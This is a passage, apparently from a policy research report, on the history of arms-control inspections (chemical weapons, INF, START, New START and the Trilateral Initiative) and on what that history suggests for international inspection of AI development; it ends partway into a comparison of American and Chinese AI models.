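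Section 307 does the most harm, and it was not needed for ratification, since the Senate had already consented without it. It lets the president refuse a challenge inspection of a secret American base, the kind of access that Washington itself proposed in 1984. A government that has reserved a right to refuse cannot easily condemn another for refusing, although the section's defenders can say that a president would rarely use it, that inspectors would report the refusal, and that the Council would then take up the matter. Routine inspection of declared American plants survived more or less intact. No government has yet requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so the harm is still expected rather than observed.

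### What Russia weighed

Russia, which had the largest chemical stockpile, ratified on 5 November 1997, six months after the United States. According to *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a 1996 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, President Yeltsin had long supported the treaty, and the general who commanded Russia's chemical forces had urged the Duma, the lower house of parliament, to approve it.

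The main obstacle was the cost of destroying the stocks, which Russia could not afford on its own. Senators had expected Moscow to hold out for American money. Condition 14 barred the administration from accepting any Russian ratification that depended on American financial guarantees, but it let Washington pay for destruction if Moscow did not make payment a condition of joining. Russian officials could thus expect help without a promise of it, and much of the help did come through the Nunn-Lugar program. The treaty also gave members ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension of five, and let them reduce costs by converting some weapons plants to civil production. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that Russia would use both the extension and the conversion option.

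Staying out of the treaty also had disadvantages for Russia. *Chemical weapons ban in force*, a 1997 report in the trade magazine Process Engineering, mentions the embargoes that countries outside the treaty faced. Russia would also have had no vote in the body that ran the inspection teams and no one on them, since only citizens of member states could be inspectors. The American ratification in April had made this worse, because the United States was now a member and Russia was not.

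It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most to the Duma. Russia needed foreign money to carry out the treaty, which gives some support to the bargaining-power view. But the treaty imposed the same obligations on every member, unlike the Nunn-Lugar agreement with its one-sided audits, and some of the pressure to join came from a general whose own forces would lose their weapons.

### The drug makers and the biological protocol

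The American drug makers' association had supported the chemical treaty, which placed little burden on the industry because it exempted plants that made their chemicals through biological processes, as many drug companies do. From 1995, governments met in Geneva to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the association was much less friendly to it. The draft would have sent small teams to declared laboratories chosen at random. The association opposed such visits and would accept inspections only after a specific accusation.

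Their doubts had a technical basis. An inspector at a pesticide works can test for a list of forbidden substances without learning anything else, but a biological plant's main secret may be the organism in the tank, and anyone who takes a sample can grow more of it. Inspectors were also unlikely to find much, because the operators could sterilize the equipment between batches. The chemical companies also had a damaged reputation to repair.

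On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft, even if it was reworded. He argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger commercial secrets and the country's defenses against germ weapons. The talks collapsed, so the Senate never had to vote on it.

The drug companies were not solely responsible for the outcome in 2001. The US government was still protecting its own defensive research, as it had in 1991. It had recently built a small germ plant in secret from commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and inspectors might well have asked about it. Because the companies and the government both objected, the case cannot show whose view would have prevailed if they had disagreed. In 1997 the chemical companies and the president had both wanted the treaty,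 but a determined minority in Congress still obtained the warrants, the rule on samples and, a year later, the president's right to refuse inspections.

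## Whose inspectors: the rival's own or an international body's

The missile treaties allowed no foreign inspectors in American plants except Soviet, and later Russian, ones. This ruled out what Senator Helms warned of in 1997, that inspectors from Iran or China might demand an American company's records. The chemical convention gave inspections to the staff of the OPCW, who come from many member states, and the IAEA sends a similarly mixed staff to check civil nuclear material. The five explanations of why states accept inspection do not establish which kind of inspector a great power will tolerate.

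Governments trust reports from their own officers. When Lieutenant Colonel Peterson's team looked into the canister at Votkinsk in March 1990 and saw three stages, Washington heard this directly from Americans, without a committee having to agree on the wording. A government can also compare its inspectors' reports with satellite photographs and intercepts that it would not give to an international office. It can also retaliate in kind. If Moscow had begun refusing short-notice visits, the United States would soon have closed its bases to Soviet teams. That threat works only where both sides want the visits, so it was little help in the dispute over the American X-ray machine.

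Without an international staff, each government in a treaty with 190 members might have to deal with 189 foreign inspectorates, and most could not afford to run one of their own. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The accused government can still deny them, but other countries no longer have to choose between two rivals' accounts.

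A state may also find it easier to admit an international team than its rival's officers, but an international team can include the rival's nationals. In 1958 Secretary of State Dulles wanted to keep the IAEA out of Western Europe partly because its teams might include Soviet inspectors. To prevent this, the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes nationals of both the accuser and the accused from challenge inspections. Even so, international teams can contain spies, as Iraq found in the 1990s when the CIA penetrated the teams inspecting it.

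### How the rules differ

The staffing figures in this table come from Leklem and Maheshwari.

| | INF and START | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | The other party's officers, officials and contractors | About 100 international civil servants | International civil servants, who carry out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities |
| Objecting to a named inspector | Each government saw the other's list in advance and could object to names on it | A member can reject someone in advance, but not after it has notice of an inspection | A state can object, and the agency then proposes someone else |
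| Findings | Both team leaders signed the report, and each government kept a copy | The report goes to the director-general and, after a challenge inspection, to the Executive Council | The agency keeps plant data confidential and reports its conclusions |
| Judging a breach | Each government for itself, after talks in a joint commission | The Executive Council and the full membership | The Board of Governors, a committee of member governments |

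The right to reject inspectors lets a state keep out a known intelligence officer, but a state could also use it to exclude the most experienced people. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this by barring rejections once an inspection is under way.

The rules on who sees the findings matter more than who employs the inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, the US government owned everything its inspectors recorded at Votkinsk, including their monthly count of SS-25s, which the treaty did not limit. An international body gives a rival less information it can use, because it shares its conclusions but not its inspectors' notes. This makes inspection safer for the inspected state, but the state that asked for it finds the results less convincing.

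No higher authority enforced the missile treaties, so each government decided for itself whether the other had cheated. That was enough in the X-ray dispute because both wanted to keep the treaty. International bodies have a procedure for judging a breach, but its last step depends on the great powers. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can impose serious penalties, so they refer the worst cases to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA reported Iran for its secret nuclear work, and the sanctions that followed led to the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical convention, but Russia, which had a veto in the Security Council, shielded Syria from anything harsher. Russia would also veto penalties for its own breaches.

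### The Uppsala counts

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, keeps a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. The centre released the first version in June 2024 and a larger one a year later, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students spent two days analyzing the database for lessons about AI. Their results are short posts that have not been peer reviewed.

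Two of the teams used the same 99 "verified compliance mechanisms", individual treaty provisions for checking, dated from 1959 to 2015. The data classify each one by whether the inspectors belong to the parties themselves, a body that the agreement created, or an organization that already existed. The data also record whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral, what the check was for (an initial declaration, an update, a challenge or the completion of a task), and whether access covered an area or a particular item.

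In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report that 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, or 95 percent, used the parties' own inspectors. Of the 38 mechanisms in multilateral agreements, the paper's percentages imply that 20 used the parties' own inspectors, ten used a body the treaty had created and eight used an existing body. Institutions accounted for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall but 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspection. Chennery and colleagues conclude that the number of parties is the "dominant predictor" of the type of inspector, and that the challenge figures show that institutional credibility matters when the parties are adversaries.

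The counts describe the treaties well enough, but they can't support either conclusion as a causal claim. The team compared two variables at a time and held nothing else constant. The 99 mechanisms also aren't independent decisions, because they come from 31 agreements by Chennery and colleagues' count and 33 by Leklem and Maheshwari's. If the coders entered START's many kinds of inspection separately, that one negotiation, in which the same officials wanted the same kind of inspector throughout, would count as much as several smaller treaties.

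Washington and Moscow had other reasons to use their own inspectors, since both had large intelligence services and weapons that few others possessed. Challenge provisions may cluster in multilateral treaties because those treaties cover many civil plants, where undeclared sites are a bigger worry. The database also leaves out agreements that governments failed to reach, such as the 2001 draft protocol on biological weapons. It records what treaties permit, which can differ greatly from what governments do under them.

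*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by a third team from the same event, sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight and finds that nearly 40 percent had none. It misdescribes the top level, verified compliance, as access by an independent body such as the IAEA. By the other teams' counts, 78 of the 99 mechanisms in that category used the parties' own inspectors, so the description fits about a fifth of them.

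In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how thorough inspections were on a scale from 0 to 100. START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. All three were bilateral treaties that used the parties' own inspectors. The 2015 deal with Iran, which used IAEA inspectors, scored 48.82. The team gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, which favors long, detailed treaties like START, and readers can change the ranking by changing the weights. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry". That explanation fits the American and Soviet treaties but not Iran, a much weaker state that accepted thorough inspection to get sanctions lifted.

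### Plutonium under three keys

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to combine the two kinds of inspection. Under their plan, known as the Trilateral Initiative, the two rivals would submit plutonium and uranium from their weapons programs to permanent international monitoring. Thomas Shea ran the IAEA office for the initiative throughout, and his article is the fullest account (Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*).

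Existing rules did not cover such material. In 1993 the United States had put ten tons of highly enriched uranium and two tons of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but it could withdraw them at any time. The new arrangement would be irreversible and would accept metal still in secret shapes. Secrecy was in one respect harder to protect with international inspectors than with American or Russian ones, because some IAEA staff come from countries that do not know how to build a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help such countries acquire one.

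The negotiators considered four levels of checking, from the lowest, at which the agency would accept only material that no longer held any secrets, to the highest, at which it would watch workers take warheads off missiles. They chose the second level, at which the agency would accept secret pieces without trying to establish that they had come from warheads. American officials were asking whether the plutonium bound for the store at Mayak had come from warheads, and checks at that level would not have established this.

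The tests compared each closed container with a few public criteria. A computer used gamma-ray measurements to determine whether plutonium was present and whether it was weapons-grade, which the three parties defined as at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The computer also combined the gamma-ray reading with a neutron count to calculate the mass and check that it was above an agreed minimum. An information barrier hid the measurements, so the inspector saw only a pass or a fail. Inspectors would then have sealed the containers and followed them to a conversion plant, where workers would have removed the plutonium's secret properties before other plants made it into reactor fuel. At the conversion plant, the inspectors would have watched the perimeter, used normal methods to measure what came out, and gone inside once a year under managed access.

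The working group chose its sample sizes on the assumption that a loss of about 1 percent of the stock could matter strategically. For the 50 tons then planned for Mayak, that is 500 kilograms, enough for more than sixty bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first weapon. Inspections that tolerate an error that large are reassuring only when the owner still has thousands of other warheads, as both countries did.

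In September 2001 the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, and Russia's atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, met the IAEA's director general in Vienna to review progress on the Trilateral Initiative (IAEA 2001). Shea writes that two months later the two countries were very close to settling a model agreement. By the IAEA's general conference in autumn 2002 they had closed the initiative, called it a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the agency. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (VCDNP 2014) records that those negotiations never took place.

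Shea blames the change of presidents in both countries. George W. Bush's administration rejected a disarmament program, adopted by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members in 2000, that included support for the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested in the initiative than Boris Yeltsin's. A separate American-Russian agreement in 2000 on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over. The working group's final report found no technical obstacle. That finding is a little generous, because Shea said at the 2014 seminar that nobody had worked out how to build an instrument that both the owner and the inspectors could trust.

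The initiative would probably have failed even with a perfect instrument. It was meant mainly to reassure countries without nuclear weapons, which had nothing to withhold if Washington and Moscow lost interest. The two governments could already use START to inspect what worried them most about each other. The initiative suggests that rivals need a reason of their own to let international inspectors start work. It is poor evidence that rivals reject such inspectors on principle, since both governments accepted them on paper.

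### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

The OPCW has never used its power to inspect any site at short notice, according to *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, a 2026 article from the exiled Russian news site Meduza. Governments have had occasions to request such an inspection.

In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet chemists, poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. In August 2020 another Novichok agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's specialists confirmed the agent's identity both times but did not formally find that Russia had broken the convention. In October 2021, 45 governments put questions to Russia under the convention's rules and gave it ten days to answer, as Hennop (2021) reported for AFP. Russia denied any involvement.

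Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. They took the case to the OPCW because the chemical convention covers toxins and, unlike the biological one, has a working system for checking compliance, as Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* explains. At the OPCW they again requested clarification rather than an inspection, and the chair of the Executive Council circulated Russia's reply on 13 March 2026 (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)).

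The war in Ukraine has followed the same pattern. In May 2024 the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. That same year the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW for an investigation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reported that Dutch military intelligence had linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons and that more than 2,500 people had reported symptoms. The Czech Republic (2026) told the Executive Council in March that samples with an OPCW-verified chain of custody confirmed the presence of a riot-control agent, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare. Russia has also asked the OPCW for technical help in investigating chemical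 attacks that it blames on Ukraine, and in September 2026 its envoy was still hoping for a visit (TASS's *Russia hopes to receive OPCW experts*).

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Moscow, counts three responses by member governments: diplomatic statements, keeping Russia out of the Executive Council's leadership, and requests for clarification. Russia has also lost three consecutive elections for a Council seat, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*.

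Part of the reluctance is practical. Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist who once headed the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza that someone had probably made the epibatidine in an ordinary laboratory and could easily have removed any traces before inspectors arrived. The convention's delays would leave time for that, and a report that found nothing would then help Russia. Governments have also got much of what they wanted from easier procedures. British and German officials could have samples from the victims tested without going to Russia, and Ukraine can invite specialists to its own battlefields.

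Leklem and Maheshwari offer a political explanation, that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This fits Syria and, more loosely, Russia, which is its own protector. Their data can't confirm it, because their database records treaty clauses, not governments' decisions. Their explanation also doesn't account for why nobody has challenged a weak state without allies. Whoever the target is, the accuser may have to reveal intelligence and should expect an accusation in return. American officials would also have to explain why their own law lets the president refuse such an inspection.

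By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, used their full quota of short-notice visits in the first six years of the INF Treaty. These visits implied no accusation, so neither government needed a reason to request one. Both also sent their own officers and kept what they learned. The quota may have mattered more than the inspectors' nationality, so the difference in use does not show that rivals' inspectors do better than international ones.

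### Two plans for AI inspectors

The Uppsala teams drew different conclusions about AI from the same 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues would begin with what they call bilateral government-to-lab oversight, in which a government checks an AI company, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. The historical figures support this first step less than the team supposes, because the bilateral mechanisms were between two governments, each checking the other's program. American officials inspecting an American laboratory would reassure Americans, but China would have to rely on Washington's word for the result.

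Leklem and Maheshwari want a new international organization from the start, and they set aside whether the United States and China would agree to one. It would follow the OPCW in its staffing and its dealings with industry. It would mostly monitor remotely and continuously, using data on electricity supply, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Their model for this is the network of 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear tests under the 1996 test ban treaty. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a government asked. An unexplained jump in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

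The automatic trigger is the best idea in either plan, since it would remove the step at which the chemical convention has stalled. But somebody has to decide how large a jump sets it off, and Americans argued for years over the yields of Soviet tests even though they had far better physics to go on. Much of the AI data would also come from the governments and companies under inspection, whereas the test ban network runs its own instruments.

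Leklem and Maheshwari see other difficulties. They estimate that senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for an inspector at the IAEA or the OPCW. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years. AI changes so fast that the rules would need constant revision, whereas the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. They suggest a clause forbidding members to obstruct one another's national technical means. All ten such clauses in the database are in bilateral treaties.

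Miars and colleagues think developers could report on their most advanced models and accept checks triggered by particular events, but that deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to justify. Tefera and colleagues, who write about autonomous weapons, would start without the great powers, on the model of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China were not among the 111 states that signed that ban, so a similar treaty would not bring inspectors to the United States or China.

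If only those two countries inspected each other, the argument from numbers would no longer apply, and that argument is the main reason treaties have used international staff. A neutral team could still spare each government from admitting its rival's officers. But its members would go home to many countries, and a government protecting its AI secrets would have to worry about leaks to any of them.

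## What happened to inspections when the conditions changed

As of late 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had inspected the other's nuclear sites since 2020. This decline tests the explanations for why the two countries once allowed inspections. If parity, fear or Russian weakness made inspections acceptable, inspections should have continued while that condition held and weakened when it ended.

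| What ended | Forces | Threat and relations | Money | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF inspections, May 2001 | Both sides at zero in the banned class | Low threat, workable relations | American aid to Russia | None, because the treaty set the date |
| START I, December 2009 | Roughly equal and shrinking | Much less suspicion than in 1991 | Russia richer, some aid continuing | Parity and bargaining power, for the loss of portal monitoring |
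| INF Treaty, August 2019 | Zero on paper, but Washington said Russia had a new missile | Poor relations | Little weight | Parity, in part |
| New START visits, 2020 | Equal ceilings | Poor relations, but both sides kept the treaty | No weight | None, because of the pandemic |
| Russian consent to visits, 2022–23 | Equal ceilings, which both sides still observed | War in Ukraine | Western sanctions on Russia | Information, in part |
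| New START, February 2026 | Equal ceilings, with China's arsenal growing | War continuing, no negotiations | Little weight | Parity, for the failure to replace it |

### The INF Treaty after the inspectors left

The INF Treaty had no end date, but the right to make short-notice inspections under it lapsed on 31 May 2001. After that the two governments relied on satellites and other national technical means, according to *INF Treaty*, a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group. The negotiators had fixed the timetable in 1987, so the end of the visits is not evidence of what either government would tolerate in 2001.

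Moscow later became unhappy with the ban itself. In February 2007 the defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told the Russian parliament that the loss of the SS-20s had left Russia much weaker. Three days later President Putin suggested reconsidering the treaty because many other countries were working on missiles that Russia and the United States could not have under it. A year later, Russian diplomats proposed extending the ban to the whole world. Russia's argument was about parity with countries outside the treaty.

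In November 2012 American officials told senators in a classified session that Russia was breaking the treaty. They first said so publicly in July 2014, when they described a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers but did not name it or say when it was tested. Analysts later identified it as the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. In 2017 Washington said that Russia had deployed the missile. Moscow denied the accusations and accused the United States of testing missiles similar to banned ones, building drones that met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and later opening an illegal missile defense site in Romania. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian officer, said that American violations were "a lot more numerous".

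The old inspections might not have settled this. They covered only listed sites, and the dispute was about how far a missile could fly, which an inspector cannot tell by looking into a canister. The Soviet Union and the United States had the same problem with the Oka in 1987. American intelligence found the later missile without inspectors, but the evidence was secret, so it could not convince anyone who distrusted American intelligence.

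The treaty's joint commission met for the thirty-first time in December 2017 but did not settle the dispute. By then the Pentagon had begun research on a banned missile, hoping to push Moscow back into compliance. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw from the treaty, and it ended on 2 August 2019. The inspections had stopped eighteen years earlier, so the dispute cannot have caused them to end.

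### Fewer visits under New START

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and its inspections ended. A 2002 treaty still limited deployed warheads but had no verification rules. For fourteen months, until New START took effect on 5 February 2011, neither country had the right to enter the other's missile bases. Both governments wanted inspections back, and the visits resumed without difficulty.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 short-notice inspections under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), a paper by an American group that supported the treaty, argued that the drop was smaller than it looked. Russia had 35 sites open to inspection, while Russia and the other former Soviet republics had had about 70 under START I. The yearly rate therefore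 rose from one inspection for every two and a half sites to about one for every two. Ten of the 18 inspections were at bases with working missiles, submarines or bombers, and each covered what had taken two inspections under START I. The other eight were at sites that held only weapons out of service, such as storage depots.

New START also let inspectors check the actual number of warheads on a missile. START I had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile, and in its last data exchange, in July 2009, that rule gave the United States more than 5,900 warheads when the Pentagon said it had deployed fewer than 2,200. Under New START each government declared the actual number on each missile, and inspectors chose one missile at the base and counted its warheads, which the hosts could still cover.

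New START also relaxed other START rules. Each side had to share flight-test data for no more than five missiles a year, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and inspectors could no longer check mobile missiles that had left their bases on exercise. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) attributes many of START's detailed provisions to the uncertainty and suspicion of the late Cold War. If so, the lighter rules lend some support to the shared-danger view, since the two sides asked for less inspection when they were less afraid of each other. But they also had fewer sites to check and wanted a cheaper system, which may also explain the change.

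The Bush administration agreed to withdraw the American monitors from the Votkinsk missile plant, and when the Obama administration tried to get them back, Russia refused. It agreed only to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. By then Russia was in a strong enough position to refuse, and it had complained that the monitoring was one-sided, so the refusal is expected under both the bargaining-power view and the parity view.

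On the bargaining-power view, a recovered Russia should also have cut back the reciprocal inspections, but it did not. In 2011 each country carried out all 18 of its inspections, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), an American government statement. The negotiators had even agreed on what inspectors could bring, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that each country had grown used to having its forces "laid bare" to the other. The two governments, though very different in wealth, inspected each other on equal terms for about a decade, including after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

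### From the pandemic to the suspension

The Covid-19 pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. That year the Trump administration offered a short extension of the treaty if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia declined. In February 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years with no new conditions, although inspections had not resumed.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspection. *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports Moscow's explanation that Western sanctions had closed the airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, made transit visas hard to get and blocked payments for services, so the Americans could inspect and the Russians could not. If this lack of reciprocity was the true reason, flights and visas would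 have solved the problem.

Putin's later explanations make that doubtful. On 31 January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach for refusing inspections. Three weeks later, in a speech, Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. According to Daily Maverick (2023), he said that NATO wanted to "inflict a strategic defeat on us and crawl into our nuclear facilities". He also said inspections made no sense when the United States and its allies had helped Ukraine attack Russian nuclear sites, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Russia suspends nuclear arms pact*. Visas had become a minor issue, since Russia would return only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine, and future talks would have to include Britain and France.

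The information view can explain part of this. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government keeps inspectors out when the other side could use their findings in a war. While the two countries were at peace, seeing inside a Russian base was of little military use to Washington. With American weapons and intelligence going to Ukraine, the same visit might have been more useful. But inspectors mainly counted covered warheads, and Washington had received lists of Russian bases and weapons for twelve years, so Ukraine would have learned very little from a few more visits. Putin's conditions suggest that he was using the inspections as leverage, since Washington wanted them and he could withhold them.

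The war also does not fit a simple version of the shared-danger view. In January 2022 Russia, the United States and the three other recognized nuclear powers jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The war that began weeks later made nuclear war more likely, which should have strengthened the case for inspection if fear of nuclear war were enough. Instead, Russia and the United States, each now regarding the other as an enemy, gave up inspections. Russia also stopped handing over data on its forces, and the United States stopped in return. They did keep the warnings that reduced the risk of accidental war. In June 2023 they agreed to go on notifying each other of missile launches and large exercises, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.

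### Equal numbers and no inspectors

Russia and the United States were still at parity when New START expired on 5 February 2026. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimated that Russia had 4,309 warheads and the United States 3,700 at the start of 2025, including those in storage, according to TASS. Both governments said they were keeping to the treaty's ceilings during the suspension. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian breach, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

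Equal forces were not enough to keep inspectors in, just as they had not been enough to bring them in during the 1970s. This does not refute the claim that a weaker country will refuse inspection, because neither country was much weaker. European Security & Defence's *Putin calls halt to New START* (2023) reported that Putin, in the speech suspending the treaty, also warned against any attempt to upset nuclear parity. He clearly valued parity, but he offered to keep only the treaty's ceilings on forces, not the inspections, so parity gave Russia a reason to limit its forces but not to let anyone check them.

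Each side could reply that the count left out other rivals. Moscow wanted the British and French arsenals included, but by SIPRI's estimates these add only 515 warheads to the American 3,700, which leaves the Western total slightly below Russia's. Washington's argument about China is stronger. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) describes the American worry about facing two nuclear equals at once as China's arsenal grows. A ceiling that matches Russia might then be too low for the United States. This helps explain why Washington did not want to renew the limits in 2026, but not why Russia closed its bases to inspectors in 2022, when China's growth was not among its complaints.

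Satellites cannot replace the warhead counts that the two sides lost. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could go from 400 warheads on its land-based missiles to as many as 800, and that Russia could add about 400 to its own. If both loaded everything they could, the deployed arsenals might nearly double. National technical means led the United States to suspect that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but they could not confirm it. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* adds that American law had required regular reports to Congress on Russian forces and compliance, and that these lapsed with the treaty.

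The state of relations between the governments explains the sequence better than any other single factor, though none of the five views puts it first. During the Cold War the two governments mostly kept arms control separate from their other disputes, though the Senate never ratified the 1979 SALT treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Russia now rejects that separation. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in 2023 that Moscow could not single out the issues that interested the Americans and ignore its own. China took a similar position when it broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan. An inspection agreement between Washington and Beijing could be interrupted in the same way, however well its technical rules worked.

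### A gap in the treaty record

Tefera and colleagues, the Uppsala team that sorted 128 agreements by level of oversight, see New START's end as part of a longer decline they call the "Great Expiry". They count 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. They conclude that such agreements need "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that that moment has passed.

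The drop is real, but it measures new agreements rather than inspections. In the 2000s, when nobody signed a new agreement of this kind, Americans and Russians were still visiting each other's missile bases under START, and the OPCW was inspecting chemical plants. The missile base visits stopped only in 2020, because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to let them resume although New START was still in force. The 17 agreements of the 1990s were also not separate successes. START and the chemical convention both came out of talks that had begun in the 1980s, and the same political thaw made it possible to finish both.

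The explanation about trust also conflicts with the team's claim that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Those are reasons for distrust. The INF Treaty fits this second account better, since the Americans watched the gates at Votkinsk because they suspected cheating. But in 2022 the stakes and suspicion were both high, and inspections ended anyway. Inspections also seem to require some confidence that the other side is not about to attack, which the Uppsala counts cannot measure.

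### What had replaced New START by late 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally answered. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Federation of American Scientists, citing the news site Axios, noted that neither president had approved such a deal. On 11 February Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

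Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good," 2026). In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for talks to resume urgently and said that the world was without a legal framework for nuclear stability for the first time in history, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Кремъл настоява за спешно подновяване на ядрения диалог със САЩ*). It was not the first time, because no such framework existed before 1972.

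On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening. But the same morning, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 warheads in return for a halt to their build-up. On SIPRI's figures, that would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads to China's 600. If Trump reported the request accurately, Beijing was asking for a smaller American lead rather than equality.

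Proposals for a successor to New START disagree about inspections. Russia has offered numerical limits without them. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes nearly the opposite. Albertson wants a treaty with Russia based on inspections and information exchanges rather than numerical limits. He calls New START after 2023 a "hollow shell" because its limits remained without the means to check them. The Federation thinks inspectors are politically implausible for now and suggests that governments use their own and commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. Verification would then be roughly what it was under SALT in the 1970s.

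The Shenzhen statement set no date for the new dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that Chinese officials promised further working-level contact and that Putin told journalists afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

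## Whether the leading AI powers are near enough to equal

After New START lapsed, Washington and Moscow could still compare their forces in warheads and launchers. The United States and China have no agreed unit for comparing their AI programs. Parity could mean that their best models are about equally capable, that they have similar amounts of advanced computing power, that whichever is behind could soon catch up, or that each is about equally exposed to the other's systems. Whether they are near parity depends on the measure, since American labs have many times more computing power than Chinese ones, but the best Chinese models trail by only about half a year.

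### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, every model at the top of an index by the research organization Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests, has come from the United States. In April the US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), gave nine tests to V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills.

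Some of these comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The strongest open-weight models of mid-2026 were Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries.

| Source | Comparison | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
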